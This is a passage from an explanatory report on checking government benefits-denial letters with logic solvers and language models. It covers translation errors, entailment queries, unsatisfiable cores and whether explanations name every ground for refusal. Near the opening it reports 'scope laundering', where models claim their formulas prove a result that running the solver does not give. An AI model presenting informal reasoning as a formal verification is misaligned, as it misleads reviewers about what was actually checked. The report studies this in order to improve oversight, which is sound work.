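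The models' own reports scored higher than the solver, but many claimed that the formulas showed entailment or contradiction when running them gave "neutral". This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without the invalid translations). Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, because the model reasons informally and presents its answer as a formal result. The answer may still be right if the model filled a gap sensibly, but a reviewer won't find the missing step in the formulas. An office that wants a formal check has to run the solver and use its output rather than the model's report.

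Some translations had the opposite fault and put the extra assumptions into the formulas. For a clause about returning materials on request, the formulas included permissions and continuing obligations that the clause doesn't mention.

The underlying difficulty is that solvers don't supply the unstated assumptions that legal readers do. The couple's letter doesn't mention that neither of them is elderly or disabled, but a caseworker would assume it because the gross income test wouldn't apply otherwise. If their ages are missing from the file, a solver can't prove the letter's correct conclusion that the limit bars them. A translator could add the assumption to make the letter pass. But if the 67-year-old mother's age were missing from her file, the same assumption would also pass the letter that wrongly refused her and her daughter.

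### Finding the gaps

One remedy is to list every assumption that the translator adds. Feng and colleagues' system does this for a model's written reasoning. If a step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, the system looks for a premise in the source or in common sense that would make it follow, and shows that premise in English. For example, the conclusion that someone born in 2005 is at most 18 in 2023 requires the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.

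Adding premises raised the share of SARA arguments that passed from 0.6% to 15.2%. Of the arguments that passed, 87% had the right answer, compared with 80% overall. When the researchers had a model judge the common-sense premises, it found 83.9% acceptable. Because the system searches for premises that would support a step, it could help a bad letter pass unless a person reads the list of premises.

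Wang and colleagues propose a shorter list of assumptions. A solver would find the smallest set that could turn a neutral verdict into a definite one, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. They haven't tested this, but in the couple's case it should bring the question about elderly or disabled members to someone who can check.

Another remedy is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines five times. A solver found differences between the translations for 12 of the requirements. In the paper's illustration, some translations include the end points of a temperature range and others don't, and the solver returns 33°C and 40°C as the values where they differ. After a model reworded the 12 requirements,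 the translations of each one matched.

The rewording made the text clearer, but the model could have settled on a meaning that nobody intended, so the system shows the new text to a person. As with separate encodings of a law, comparing the versions also can't reveal an assumption they all share, such as that nobody in the couple's household is elderly. Jurayj and colleagues used repetition for a different purpose, accepting a tax calculation only if two attempts matched and otherwise leaving it to a professional.

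When translations differ, choosing the most common one is risky. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) tested this approach on 20 statements about cloud security, and experts judged the chosen formula unsafe for 25% of them. The paper's own method, which sorts the translations by strictness, made no unsafe choices in those 20 cases but at least three in 152 others.

The couple's letter shows why strictness helps. If each payment is *p* dollars, the literal reading of the claim is 2*p* > 2,345 and the other reading is 2.167*p* > 2,345. The literal reading is stricter, because whenever it is true the other is true as well. A checker can therefore confirm the claim if payments are above $1,172.50, since both readings are then true, and flag it if they are about $1,082 or less, since both are then false. Between those amounts the verdict depends on the reading. The couple's $1,150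 falls in that range, so the checker should ask how often they are paid.

Asking a person is slow, but these methods reduce the work to a few specific questions. A payslip can settle the question about paydays, and a caseworker can judge the reason for leaving the job. If a model wrote the letter, there may be nobody to ask what an unclear sentence was supposed to mean, but the office can rewrite the sentence before sending it, for example as "your pay of $1,150 every two weeks comes to $2,492.05 a month". This is better than having the checker choose a reading, because the couple would still have to guess what the letter meant.

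## Running the check and reading its verdict

Once the rules, the facts and the letter's claims are in logic, a program can pass them to a solver. The solver tests only whether a set of statements can all be true together. To find out what the rules imply about a claim, the program therefore has to run the solver twice, once with the claim added and once with its opposite added.

### Two queries for each claim

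Wang and colleagues use the standard definitions. A claim is entailed if the premises and the claim's negation can't all be true at once. It is contradicted if the premises and the claim itself can't all be true at once. For a benefits letter, the premises are the rule base and the facts in the file.

| With the claim added, can everything be true? | With its opposite added, can everything be true? | Verdict |
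|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Entailed |
| No | Yes | Contradicted |
| Yes | Yes | Consistent, but not entailed |
| No | No | The premises already conflict |

The last row is easy to overlook. Suppose a file lists the household size as one on the first page and two on the second. No household fits both, so the solver returns "no" for every query. A program that ran only the entailment query would report that the refusal is entailed, and would report the same for an approval. The program should therefore check that the premises are consistent before adding any claim.

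For the man in San Diego, the premises in Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's example are:

Implies(GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize), Not(Applicant_Eligible))

HouseholdSize = 1

GrossIncome = 2678.41

GrossIncomeLimit(1) = 2082

The claim is Not(Applicant_Eligible), and adding it causes no conflict. Adding its opposite, Applicant_Eligible, causes a conflict because $2,678.41 is more than $2,082, which makes him ineligible under the rule. His ineligibility is therefore entailed.

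Hall and Eiers explain that when a claim could be false, the solver returns a counterexample, which is a situation that fits the premises but makes the claim false. Counterexamples are useful for finding missing facts. The rule above omits the exception for households with an elderly or disabled member. If we add the exception but leave the man's age and health out of the facts, the solver might return a man of 61 with the same income, and the verdict changes from entailed to consistent.

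The hearing record fills most of the gap by stating that nobody in the household was disabled or "over the age of 60". But SNAP treats people as elderly from 60, so a literal translation leaves open the possibility that the man is exactly 60. The hearing officer presumably meant that the exception didn't apply. A caseworker can confirm this from his date of birth, and the rules then again entail that he is ineligible.

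### An irrelevant reason

Suppose the county had instead written to him: "CalFresh benefits terminated because you work at Target." He does work at Target, but no rule makes Target employees ineligible.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's check accepts an explanation if the solver finds no conflict. The reasoning here would be Implies(WorksAtTarget, Not(Applicant_Eligible)). This man works at Target and is ineligible, so the implication is true of him, the solver finds no conflict, and the check accepts the irrelevant reason.

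An entailment query on the whole file doesn't catch the problem either. His income makes him ineligible whatever reason the letter gives, so the query confirms the decision without testing the reason. To do that, the program has to give the solver the rules and only the facts the letter cites, then check whether the person could still be eligible. A Target employee who earns $500 a month could be eligible, so the reason fails.

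| Query | "Your income exceeds the limit" | "You work at Target" |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rules, the whole file, the reason and the refusal all be true? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the rules and the whole file entail the refusal? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the rules and the cited facts alone entail the refusal? | Yes | No |

The last query has to leave the letter's own conditional out of the premises, because a solver that starts from "Target employees are ineligible" will conclude that this employee is ineligible. Once the rule base includes exceptions, the program also has to add the facts from the file that rule them out, such as the man's age, because a letter about income would rarely mention those facts.

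The verdict also depends on whether the rule base lists every ground for refusal. The three rules that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla print, like the SNAP formulas for the two income tests, can't establish that anyone is eligible, so they can't contradict a refusal. If the county refused someone who earned $500 a month and passed every other test, and cited the job at Target, the check would still classify the refusal as consistent.

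Adding the missing rule, that anyone who passes every test is eligible, would make the solver correctly flag that refusal as inconsistent. But if the list of tests omits a ground for refusal, such as a work requirement, the solver will also flag correct refusals based on that ground. An agency should therefore add the rule only after someone has confirmed that the list is complete. Even then, the Target letter to the man in San Diego would pass the consistency test because he is ineligible, and only the query on the cited facts would catch it.

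### Naming the provisions in conflict

When a solver finds a conflict, a caseworker needs to know which rules caused it. The program can label each rule with its paragraph number, and the solver then returns the labels of a group of statements that can't all be true. This group is called an *unsatisfiable core*.

A core may contain statements that have nothing to do with the conflict. To remove them, a program can take out one statement at a time and rerun the solver, putting the statement back only if the conflict disappears. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses this method when a solver can't supply a core.

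*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives an example from Taiwan's financial regulator. An insurer's capital was 111.09% of the amount used to measure its risk. The rules put ratios from 50% up to 150% in level 3, where an insurer faces a penalty unless it completes several corrective measures. This insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out. The researchers added the statement that no penalty was due, and the solver found a conflict. The core contained the rule that sets the level, the rule on penalties and the rule on level 3 measures. These rules are based on two articles of the Insurance Act.

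The case description didn't cover all the other measures. The system sensibly left those facts open instead of assuming they were false. The conflict remained either way, because the unexecuted plan was enough to trigger the penalty.

If the solver doesn't find the violation that the regulator found, the system regenerates the encoding until the solver finds it. The system's agreement with the regulator across 87 cases is therefore weak evidence that the regulator was right. This part of the design would also be unsuitable for checking decisions, because a benefits office that adjusted its encoded rules until they matched each decision would never find a wrong decision.

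A conflict can also have more than one core. Suppose a letter approves Dana when her income is $2,300 against a limit of $2,000 and her savings are $5,000 against a limit of $3,000. Either rule alone contradicts the approval, so there are two cores, but the solver may return only one. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla therefore advise treating a core as a set of provisions to look at rather than as the single rule that someone broke.

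### Fifty California appeals

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested their system on 50 appeal decisions from California's public registry, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They chose cases that each rested on a single provision. They didn't have the original case files, so they used software to extract the county's explanation, the outcome and the facts from each written decision.

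They ran every case twice, once with the county's actual outcome and once with that outcome reversed. The solver should find the actual outcome consistent with the explanation and the reversed outcome in conflict with it.

| Category | Accuracy, actual outcome | Accuracy, reversed outcome | F1 for locating the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Student status | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
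| Resources | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Residency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The paper reports an overall accuracy of 0.977, although the rows average 0.98. The F1 score combines the share of named provisions that were expected with the share of expected provisions that were named. The paper says the cores "consistently include" the expected provision. If they always did, an F1 of 0.51 in the income cases would mean that the system named about three provisions for each expected one. In the citizenship cases, it would have named about 1.4 for each expected one.

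Some of the extra provisions may not be mistakes. In the worked example, the rule on gross income has the citation §63-409.111, but the printed rule set contains the same rule under §63-301.1. If the rule base contains both, the solver could correctly return either one, but the score would count only the expected one.

The near-perfect accuracy is much less impressive than it looks, because reversing the outcome creates a letter that approves someone for having too high an income. A program could catch this error without any information about CalFresh, by flagging every approval that cites a ground for refusal. The solver's premises also included the county's own reasoning, so in the San Diego case the reversed outcome would have caused a conflict even without the manual's rule. Locating the right provision was a harder test, and the scores on it were lower.

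The runs with the actual outcomes don't show that the real notices were good, either, because they tested only for consistency, and the Target letter would have passed that test. According to the paper's abstract, the method "reveals violations of statutory requirements" in explanations that look reasonable to readers. But the researchers created the violations in this evaluation themselves, so the evaluation can't show how often real notices misstate the law. The sample also contains only people who appealed, and people who believe a false reason may never appeal.

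A more informative study would keep each outcome but change the reason, for example by substituting last year's income limit or a paragraph that doesn't apply. It could also include appeals that counties lost because of a mistake about the law, since the registry records the results.

### Amazon's seven verdicts

Bayless and colleagues' system runs both queries and has separate verdicts for text that it can't check. These are the seven, with examples adapted to food assistance:

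| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and the stated facts entail the claim | "You are not eligible, because your income of $2,678.41 is over the limit of $2,082" |
| Invalid | They contradict the claim | "You are eligible, with an income of $2,678.41 and a limit of $2,082" |
| Satisfiable | The claim is consistent with them but not entailed | "You are not eligible, because you work at Target" |
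| Impossible | The stated facts conflict with the rules or with each other | "You are 58 and over 60, so you are eligible" |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The translations differ too much | "Your pay of $1,150 twice a month is over the limit of $2,345" |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | A letter with hundreds of connected claims |
| NoTranslations | The rule base has no terms for the text | "You left your job without a good reason", if no rule mentions leaving a job |

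The system takes its facts from the text it is checking, so it runs the query that catches the Target letter. But a letter that states a false income can still be Valid, unless the office also compares the letter's facts with the file.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation for the commercial version, warns that a Valid result covers only the claims the system translated. In its example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the system may find the claim Valid. It should list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but a reviewer has to read that list to catch the omission. When a text contains several claims, the overall result is the worst of the individual results.

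For a Satisfiable claim, the system returns one situation where the claim is true and one where it is false. Bayless and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot answers no. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, the visit costs $35.75, so the answer looks right.

But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, which raises the price to $38.13 before tax. If the senior covers $15 of this with credits that cost $9, the total with tax falls to $35.34, six cents less than the senior has. The solver returned both situations. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, wrongly called the chatbot's answer valid. Opus noticed the credits but assumed, without calculating, that they would make the visit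 more expensive.

### What 99.2% soundness means

To guard against mistranslation, the system has three models translate each text. A translation's confidence score is the share of the three models whose translations support the same link between the stated facts and the conclusion. If two models translate a letter as saying that someone is ineligible and the third translates it as saying that they are eligible, the majority translation scores two-thirds. By default, the system accepts a translation only if all three models agree.

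Bayless and colleagues tested it on 522 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, 349 of which had valid answers. They made most of the other 173 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. The results cover 1,566 judgements, three for each pair. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Method | Soundness | False-positive rate | Valid answers accepted | Approvals that were wrong |
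|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon system, three of three translations agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 15.6% | 7.4% |
| Amazon system, two of three agree | 98.7% | 4.0% | 20.3% | 9.0% |
| Amazon system, one translation | 98.6% | 4.2% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Model judges, three of three approve | 98.3% | 5.0% | 29.0% | 7.9% |
| The same judges, with encoded rules instead of the document | 98.9% | 3.5% | 24.7% | 6.5% |
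| One model judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 94.8% | 15.6% | 53.5% | 12.6% |

The paper calculates soundness as one minus the share of all judgements that were wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. This system wrongly approved 13 answers in 1,566 judgements, which gives 99.2%. The paper describes this figure as the probability that content classified as valid really is valid, but that probability is 92.6%, because 163 of the 176 approvals were correct.

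If an office drafted 1,000 letters, 50 of them wrong, and the same rates held, the system would approve about 148 good letters and one bad one. Staff would have to review the other 851, about 802 of which would be fine. The researchers defend this caution by arguing that a false approval does far more harm than a false rejection in regulated work. That is reasonable for a letter that ends someone's food assistance, but staff who find nothing wrong in 19 letters out of 20 may start to skim them.

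Requiring all three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 22 to 13, but it also cut correct ones from 332 to 163, so an approved letter was no more likely to be right than with a single translation. The headline result also overstates the system's advantage over model judges. Three judges who were given the encoded rules and had to agree unanimously were nearly as sound and accepted more of the valid answers. These results all involve models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably be better at both translating and judging.

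The stronger reason to use a solver is that other people can check its work. For each definite verdict, the system lists the rules and translated facts that produced it, and an independent party can rerun the proof. A judge model's explanation may be wrong in ways that are hard to see, as the park example shows.

All but one of the paper's authors worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells the system, so they had an interest in the result. The product implements their method, according to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial AI. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the paper's main test, the strictest setting detected 15.6% of the correct responses, and its accuracy, meaning the share of all judgements that were right, was 42.7%. AWS was still advertising up to 99%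 accuracy in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), which recommends the product to finance, healthcare and legal services. A buyer should ask which measure the 99% refers to.

Later work from AWS researchers clarifies when agreement between translations is good evidence. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each text ten times and grouped the logically equivalent translations. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all ten fall into one group and rises as they spread out. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and an even split between two groups gives 0.69. When one group dominated, it usually contained the correct translation. With more disagreement, the correct translation was sometimes in the second-largest group. When the translations were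 spread widely, the largest group was no longer reliably correct.

Their results also show that repeated attempts can add little. On a set of general logic problems, the model Qwen3-14B correctly translated 42.7% of the items on its first attempt, and nine more attempts did not raise that share. All ten attempts were wrong for the other 57.3%. Qwen3-14B is a small model, so this failure rate should be much lower for a frontier model.

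### Checking each step

The queries so far test a letter's conclusion, or one reason for it, but a letter can reach the right conclusion through a wrong step. Suppose the 34-year-old couple's letter says, "Your pay of $1,150 every two weeks comes to $2,942.05 a month, which is over the limit of $2,345." The correct figure is $2,492.05. They are over the limit either way, so the letter would pass a check of the refusal alone. But if they appeal or plan a change in their hours, they will be using a figure $450 too high.

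Feng and colleagues' system, VeriCoT, checks a model's reasoning one step at a time. It translates each step and tests it against the statements it has already established. If those statements entail the step, the system adds it to them and moves on. If they contradict it, the system records an error. If they do neither and a model finds no premises to support the step, the system marks it "ungrounded".

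In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The source document gives benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. The reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, and that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, so Charlie qualifies. The document doesn't mention the age of 18, but it entails the second step because anyone 18 or younger is under 21.

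The paper then says that VeriCoT would report a contradiction for the false step "Charlie is at most 15". With the premises as written, it shouldn't. The only premise about age sets a maximum, which for Charlie is 18. The premises allow him to be 14, so "at most 15" is consistent with them but not entailed. A contradiction would require a further premise that he is at least 17.

On the SARA tax cases, 15.2% of the rationales passed the check, and 87.0% of those had the right answer. The paper's figures imply that about 79% of the rationales that failed also had the right answer, so failing was almost no evidence of a wrong answer. Most failures were due to ungrounded steps, which are unsupported but may be true.

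Even the gap in accuracy between the passing rationales (87%) and all rationales (80%) could easily be due to chance, because no more than about 57 rationales passed if each of SARA's 376 cases counted once. On the same cases, an earlier method called Explanation-Refiner passed fewer rationales (6.8%), and 92.0% of those had the right answer.

The check was more useful on simpler material. On ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic puzzles with explicit rules, 45.2% of the rationales passed, and 94.1% of those had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all rationales. Checking a benefits letter against a vetted rule base should be somewhat closer to these conditions. VeriCoT has no such rule base and instead has a model infer the rules from the source each time. Feng and colleagues, most of whom also worked at AWS, acknowledge that their system can prove a rationale follows from its premises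 but can't guarantee that the premises are right.

*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) retrieves evidence and tests steps while the model is still reasoning, whereas VeriCoT checks the reasoning after the model has finished. The newer method produced fully correct chains of reasoning more often than VeriCoT, especially on problems that needed many steps. An agency could use it when a model reasons toward a decision. It is less suited to a letter explaining a decision someone else has already made, because the model might construct a valid argument that the decision-maker never used.

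## Checking that the rationale gives every reason that matters

A true and lawful reason can still mislead if another rule also bars the person, as Dana found when she cut her hours and was still refused because of her savings. Two real rules in United States public housing can cause the same problem.

Under eCFR's *§ 5.618 Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, a housing agency may not rent to a family if the family's net assets exceed a limit or if the family owns a home it could live in and has the right to sell. The home ownership rule has exceptions. The asset limit will be $109,797 in 2027, according to *2027 Annual Inflationary Adjustments and Passbook Rate* (2026), a notice from Indiana's housing authority (IHCDA). Most agencies have to comply with both rules from January 1, 2027, under *Public Housing Agency Compliance Deadline for Sections 102 and 104* (2026), from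 the federal housing department (HUD).

Suppose a family applies that month with $80,000 in savings and a house that would bring in $40,000 after selling costs. The house counts towards net assets, which total $120,000. The agency writes, "We refused your application because your net assets of $120,000 are over the limit of $109,797." The family uses $15,000 of its savings to pay off debts and applies again with net assets of $105,000. The agency refuses again, this time because of the house.

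A better letter would have saved them the second refusal. One exception covers a family that is offering the home for sale, so they could have listed the house when they paid off the debts. Selling it without paying off the debts would not have been enough, because the $40,000 would have become cash, leaving the total at $120,000. Giving $15,000 to a relative wouldn't have worked either, because under eCFR's *§ 5.603 Definitions*, the agency counts assets that a family gave away in the previous two years.

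Arunkumar found that Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, made this mistake. Given both rules and an application from a family that broke both, it mentioned only the assets in its explanation.

### Touching every reason

A *minimal sufficient reason* is a set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever else is in the file, but would no longer guarantee it if any one of those facts were removed. The housing family has two such reasons. One is that its assets are over the limit, and the other is that it owns a suitable home and no exception applies.

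A single reason can also combine several facts. SNAP's gross income test bars the 34-year-old couple because their income is over the limit and neither of them is elderly or disabled. These two facts make one reason because neither would bar the couple on its own.

An explanation of a refusal has *recourse validity* if changing only the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval. Changing what the person is asking for doesn't count. For example, Pell Grants are federal aid for students without a bachelor's degree, so if a graduate is refused one, "apply for a loan instead" is not recourse.

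To have recourse validity, an explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every minimal sufficient reason for refusal. If it cites no changeable fact from one of these reasons, the facts in that reason stay as they are and still guarantee a refusal. The converse also holds, because if no change to the cited facts could produce an approval, the uncited facts must be enough for a refusal by themselves, so they contain a complete reason that the explanation didn't cite any part of.

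In a harder case, Dana is again over the limits for both income ($2,000) and savings ($3,000). She has also started college half-time, and the programme now bars half-time students unless they have a work-study job, which she doesn't. There are now three reasons to deny her, based on four facts.

| Facts the letter cites | Touches the income reason | Touches the savings reason | Touches the student reason | Could changing them get her approved? |
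|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | No | No | No |
| Income and savings | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Income, savings and half-time study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Income, savings and the lack of a work-study job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three facts are enough, and there are two ways to choose them. One correct reason is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. This happens in one of the rule systems Arunkumar studied, which controls what each person can do in a software project. When several reasons apply there, they all include the role the person lacks, so a letter that gives any one of them in full mentions that role.

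*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established the same relationship between the facts that guarantee a result and the facts whose change would alter it for machine-learning classifiers. Finding the smallest set of facts that includes at least one from each reason is hard in the worst case, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice. They should easily handle a benefits programme with about ten grounds for refusal.

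A checking program doesn't need to list the reasons in advance. It can fix every fact the letter leaves out at its value in the file, let the cited facts take any value, and have the solver look for an approval. If the letter cites only Dana's income, the solver finds none, and its unsatisfiable core might include the savings rule. The program then lets savings vary too and runs the solver again, and this time the core includes the student rule. Once half-time study can also vary, the solver finds an approval and returns the values that produced it, such as an income of $1,900, savings of $2,500 and no college course.

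Like the earlier checks, this one depends on a complete rule base. If the student rule were missing, the program would pass a letter that could lead Dana to reapply and be refused again.

### How often several reasons apply

Arunkumar encoded seven rule systems. Four control access to files and software, and the other three cover SNAP for a person living alone, federal student aid and public housing. Each system has few enough facts that a program could go through every possible combination. These are the counts for the benefits rules:

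| Rules | Combinations refused | Refused for two or more reasons | Share of those in which no single reason gives recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 3,108 | 2,176 (70%) | 95% |
| Federal student aid | 3,428 | 3,246 (95%) | 99.8% |
| Public housing | 2,292 | 2,204 (96%) | 100% |

The last column is a solid result about the rules. When several reasons apply, a person who is told only one and fixes it will almost always still be ineligible. But the 70% for SNAP counts possible cases, not applicants, and gives every combination equal weight, so it doesn't mean that 70% of people who are refused have several reasons against them. In the housing figures, for example, someone on a lifetime sex-offender register counts as much as someone with slightly too much in savings.

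Records of real refusals suggest that a much lower share have several reasons, at least in mortgage lending. Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024), in *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities*, studied standard 30-year home loans from 2018 to 2021. Lenders could report up to four reasons for each refusal. They gave one reason in about 85% of cases, two in 12%, three in 2% and four in 0.3%. But these are only the reasons lenders chose to report. A lender that stops at the first failed test will report one reason even if five apply, so the true share with several reasons is probably above 15%. The same figure for SNAP would be useful, and an agency could get it by running its past refusals through a complete rule base.

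### What twenty models wrote

Arunkumar then drew 60 refusals from each system, half with one reason and half with several, and had 20 language models explain them. The models received the rules, the case and the decision. They wrote 141,750 explanations under various prompts, the standard one asking for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program calculated whether changing those facts could produce an approval. On 200 explanations that a person also labelled, the person's labels and the model's led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

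On refusals with several reasons, the stronger models did far better. The table shows the range across the models in each group.

| Models | Recourse validity, standard prompt | When asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 larger open models (27 to 32 billion) | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92–99% | 96–99% |

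Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 99%, so the problem matters less for offices that use a current frontier model than for those that run a small model on their own computers, perhaps to keep applicants' data in-house. Letting open models reason before answering also helped, raising four of them from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%.

The frontier models still had trouble when a case had many reasons. These are averages for each group:

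| Reasons that apply | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Only 34 of the cases had four or more reasons, so the bottom row is the least certain. The frontier models also ran at a low reasoning setting for most of the study. When Arunkumar reran three of them at a high setting on those 34 cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

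### Why checking for correctness misses the problem

Checking whether the stated reason is right does not catch these letters. When explaining refusals with several reasons, Gemma-3-12B gave a reason that applied 88% of the time, but only 23% of its explanations offered recourse.

Arunkumar measured how well different checks separate explanations that offer recourse from those that don't. The score is the probability that a check ranks a randomly chosen explanation with recourse above a randomly chosen one without it, so 50% is chance. For small open models, checking whether the model had given a true reason scored 93% when only one reason applied, but 49% when several did.

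Language models acting as judges had the same blind spot until the question changed. Each judge rated whether the reasons were correct, and also whether the person would be approved after changing exactly the facts named and nothing else:

| Judge | "Are the reasons correct?" | "Would acting on them work?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 67% |

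Agency reviewers should probably also check whether a letter gives every reason that matters, since a caseworker who only checks whether the stated ground is true will approve the housing family's letter. The weak result for Qwen3.8-27B is a reason to be cautious about relying on a judge, because an office can't tell which judges are good enough without an exact check to compare them with. An office with a complete rule base can run the exact check instead.

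*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in other material, including contracts, administrative rules and the rules for trading basketball players. On average, 40.2% of the answers that reached the right decision gave incomplete grounds. The best of 18 existing evaluators scored 57% at telling complete grounds from incomplete ones, although the judges among them had an explicit definition of completeness. A model the researchers trained for this task scored 69%.

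The 40.2% overstates how often an applicant would be misled, because the benchmark requires more than an explanation needs to offer recourse. If a contract requires three conditions and one fails, citing that failure fully justifies a "no", but the benchmark also expects a judgement on the other two. Arunkumar's figures also show that the two standards differ, since 23% of the explanations that offered recourse were incomplete.

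### Asking for every rule

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to name every rule or missing permission that causes the refusal. This raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most five points.

The extra sentence made letters longer and somewhat less accurate. The small models' explanations cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and for ten of the 11, a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the refusal. If a letter wrongly lists Dana's rent as a reason for the refusal, she might look for a cheaper flat.

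Recourse validity barely moved when the prompt instead told three small models to say exactly what the person would need to change. Arunkumar applied the changes exactly as those explanations proposed them, and only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to an approval. Telling someone to reduce their savings doesn't help if the letter gives the wrong target or omits the house.

It is better to have the rule base work out the reasons and leave only the wording to the model. Arunkumar tried this with the same three models:

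| What the prompt contained | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules only | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| The rules, and a request for every rule | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| The rules, and the smallest change that would work | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| The rules, and every reason | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Supplying every reason probably did best because a letter can then omit a fact and still mention every reason. In Dana's case, a letter that leaves out the work-study fact but gives the other three still mentions all three reasons. The smallest change includes only necessary facts, so leaving one out makes it insufficient. Since letters sometimes left something out even when the full list was supplied, the program should also check the finished text.

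### Short letters and complete ones

Regulation B's commentary advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, explain that short lists are attractive because a credit model may weigh a very large number of factors, and reading about all of them would overwhelm an applicant.

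That argument is much weaker for benefits rules. A credit score adds up many small effects, so most factors barely matter to the result. In SNAP or public housing, any ground that applies is enough to refuse the person, so leaving out the least striking one is as harmful as leaving out any other. The cap could also exclude reasons that matter in the hardest cases. Where four or more reasons applied in Arunkumar's cases, the smallest change that would alter the result involved 4.5 facts on average. A lender with five separate grounds in its policy is free to list all five.

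An office still has to choose what kind of list to write. If Dana's letter sets out all three grounds, with her figures next to the limits, she can see and dispute each one. This matters for appeals as well as new applications, because someone who knows only about the income figure might spend weeks proving it wrong and then lose over savings. But a list of grounds doesn't tell her which changes would be enough, and she may not realise that with a work-study job she wouldn't have to leave college.

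A letter that gives only the smallest change needed to qualify is shorter and easier to act on: "You would qualify with an income of $2,000 or less, savings of $3,000 or less, and no half-time study." But the office has then chosen dropping out over a work-study job for her, perhaps because the program returned that answer first. Barocas and colleagues point out that such partial disclosure gives the decision-maker a lot of power, and that even a well-meaning one has to guess what suits the person. In their example, someone could get credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying in a job for six more months. Which is better depends on how soon they need the money and how hard a raise would be to get.

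The smallest change is also hard to identify, because changing one fact can change another. In the same example, moving to a better-paid job raises the applicant's income but resets the length of employment. A work-study job would add to Dana's income, so she would have to cut her other hours further. The solver treats these facts as independent unless someone encodes the connection. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argues for explaining decisions by the smallest change, but acknowledges that several different options will often be more informative than the single closest one.

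For benefits, giving both the full list of reasons and a set of changes that would work seems clearly best. The letter can state each reason in a line with the figure, the limit and the rule, then describe one set of changes and any easy alternative. Dana's letter would need perhaps six sentences. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on real applicants, and Arunkumar's test of readers used language models in their place. When given one reason, the models chose changes that dealt with every reason in 1% to 4% of trials. When given all the reasons, they did so in 11% to 96% of trials, depending on the model. This is weak evidence about people, but the wide range suggests that some readers would need the suggested changes as well as the list.

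Some applicants are barred by a fact they can't change. Among the SNAP combinations with several reasons, 45% included a bar that Arunkumar treated as beyond the applicant's control, such as citizenship. (The share among real applicants is unknown, for the same reason as before.) When there is such a bar, the letter should open with it and say that changing the other grounds won't help. Otherwise, even a complete and accurate list of reasons could lead someone to run down their savings and still be ineligible.

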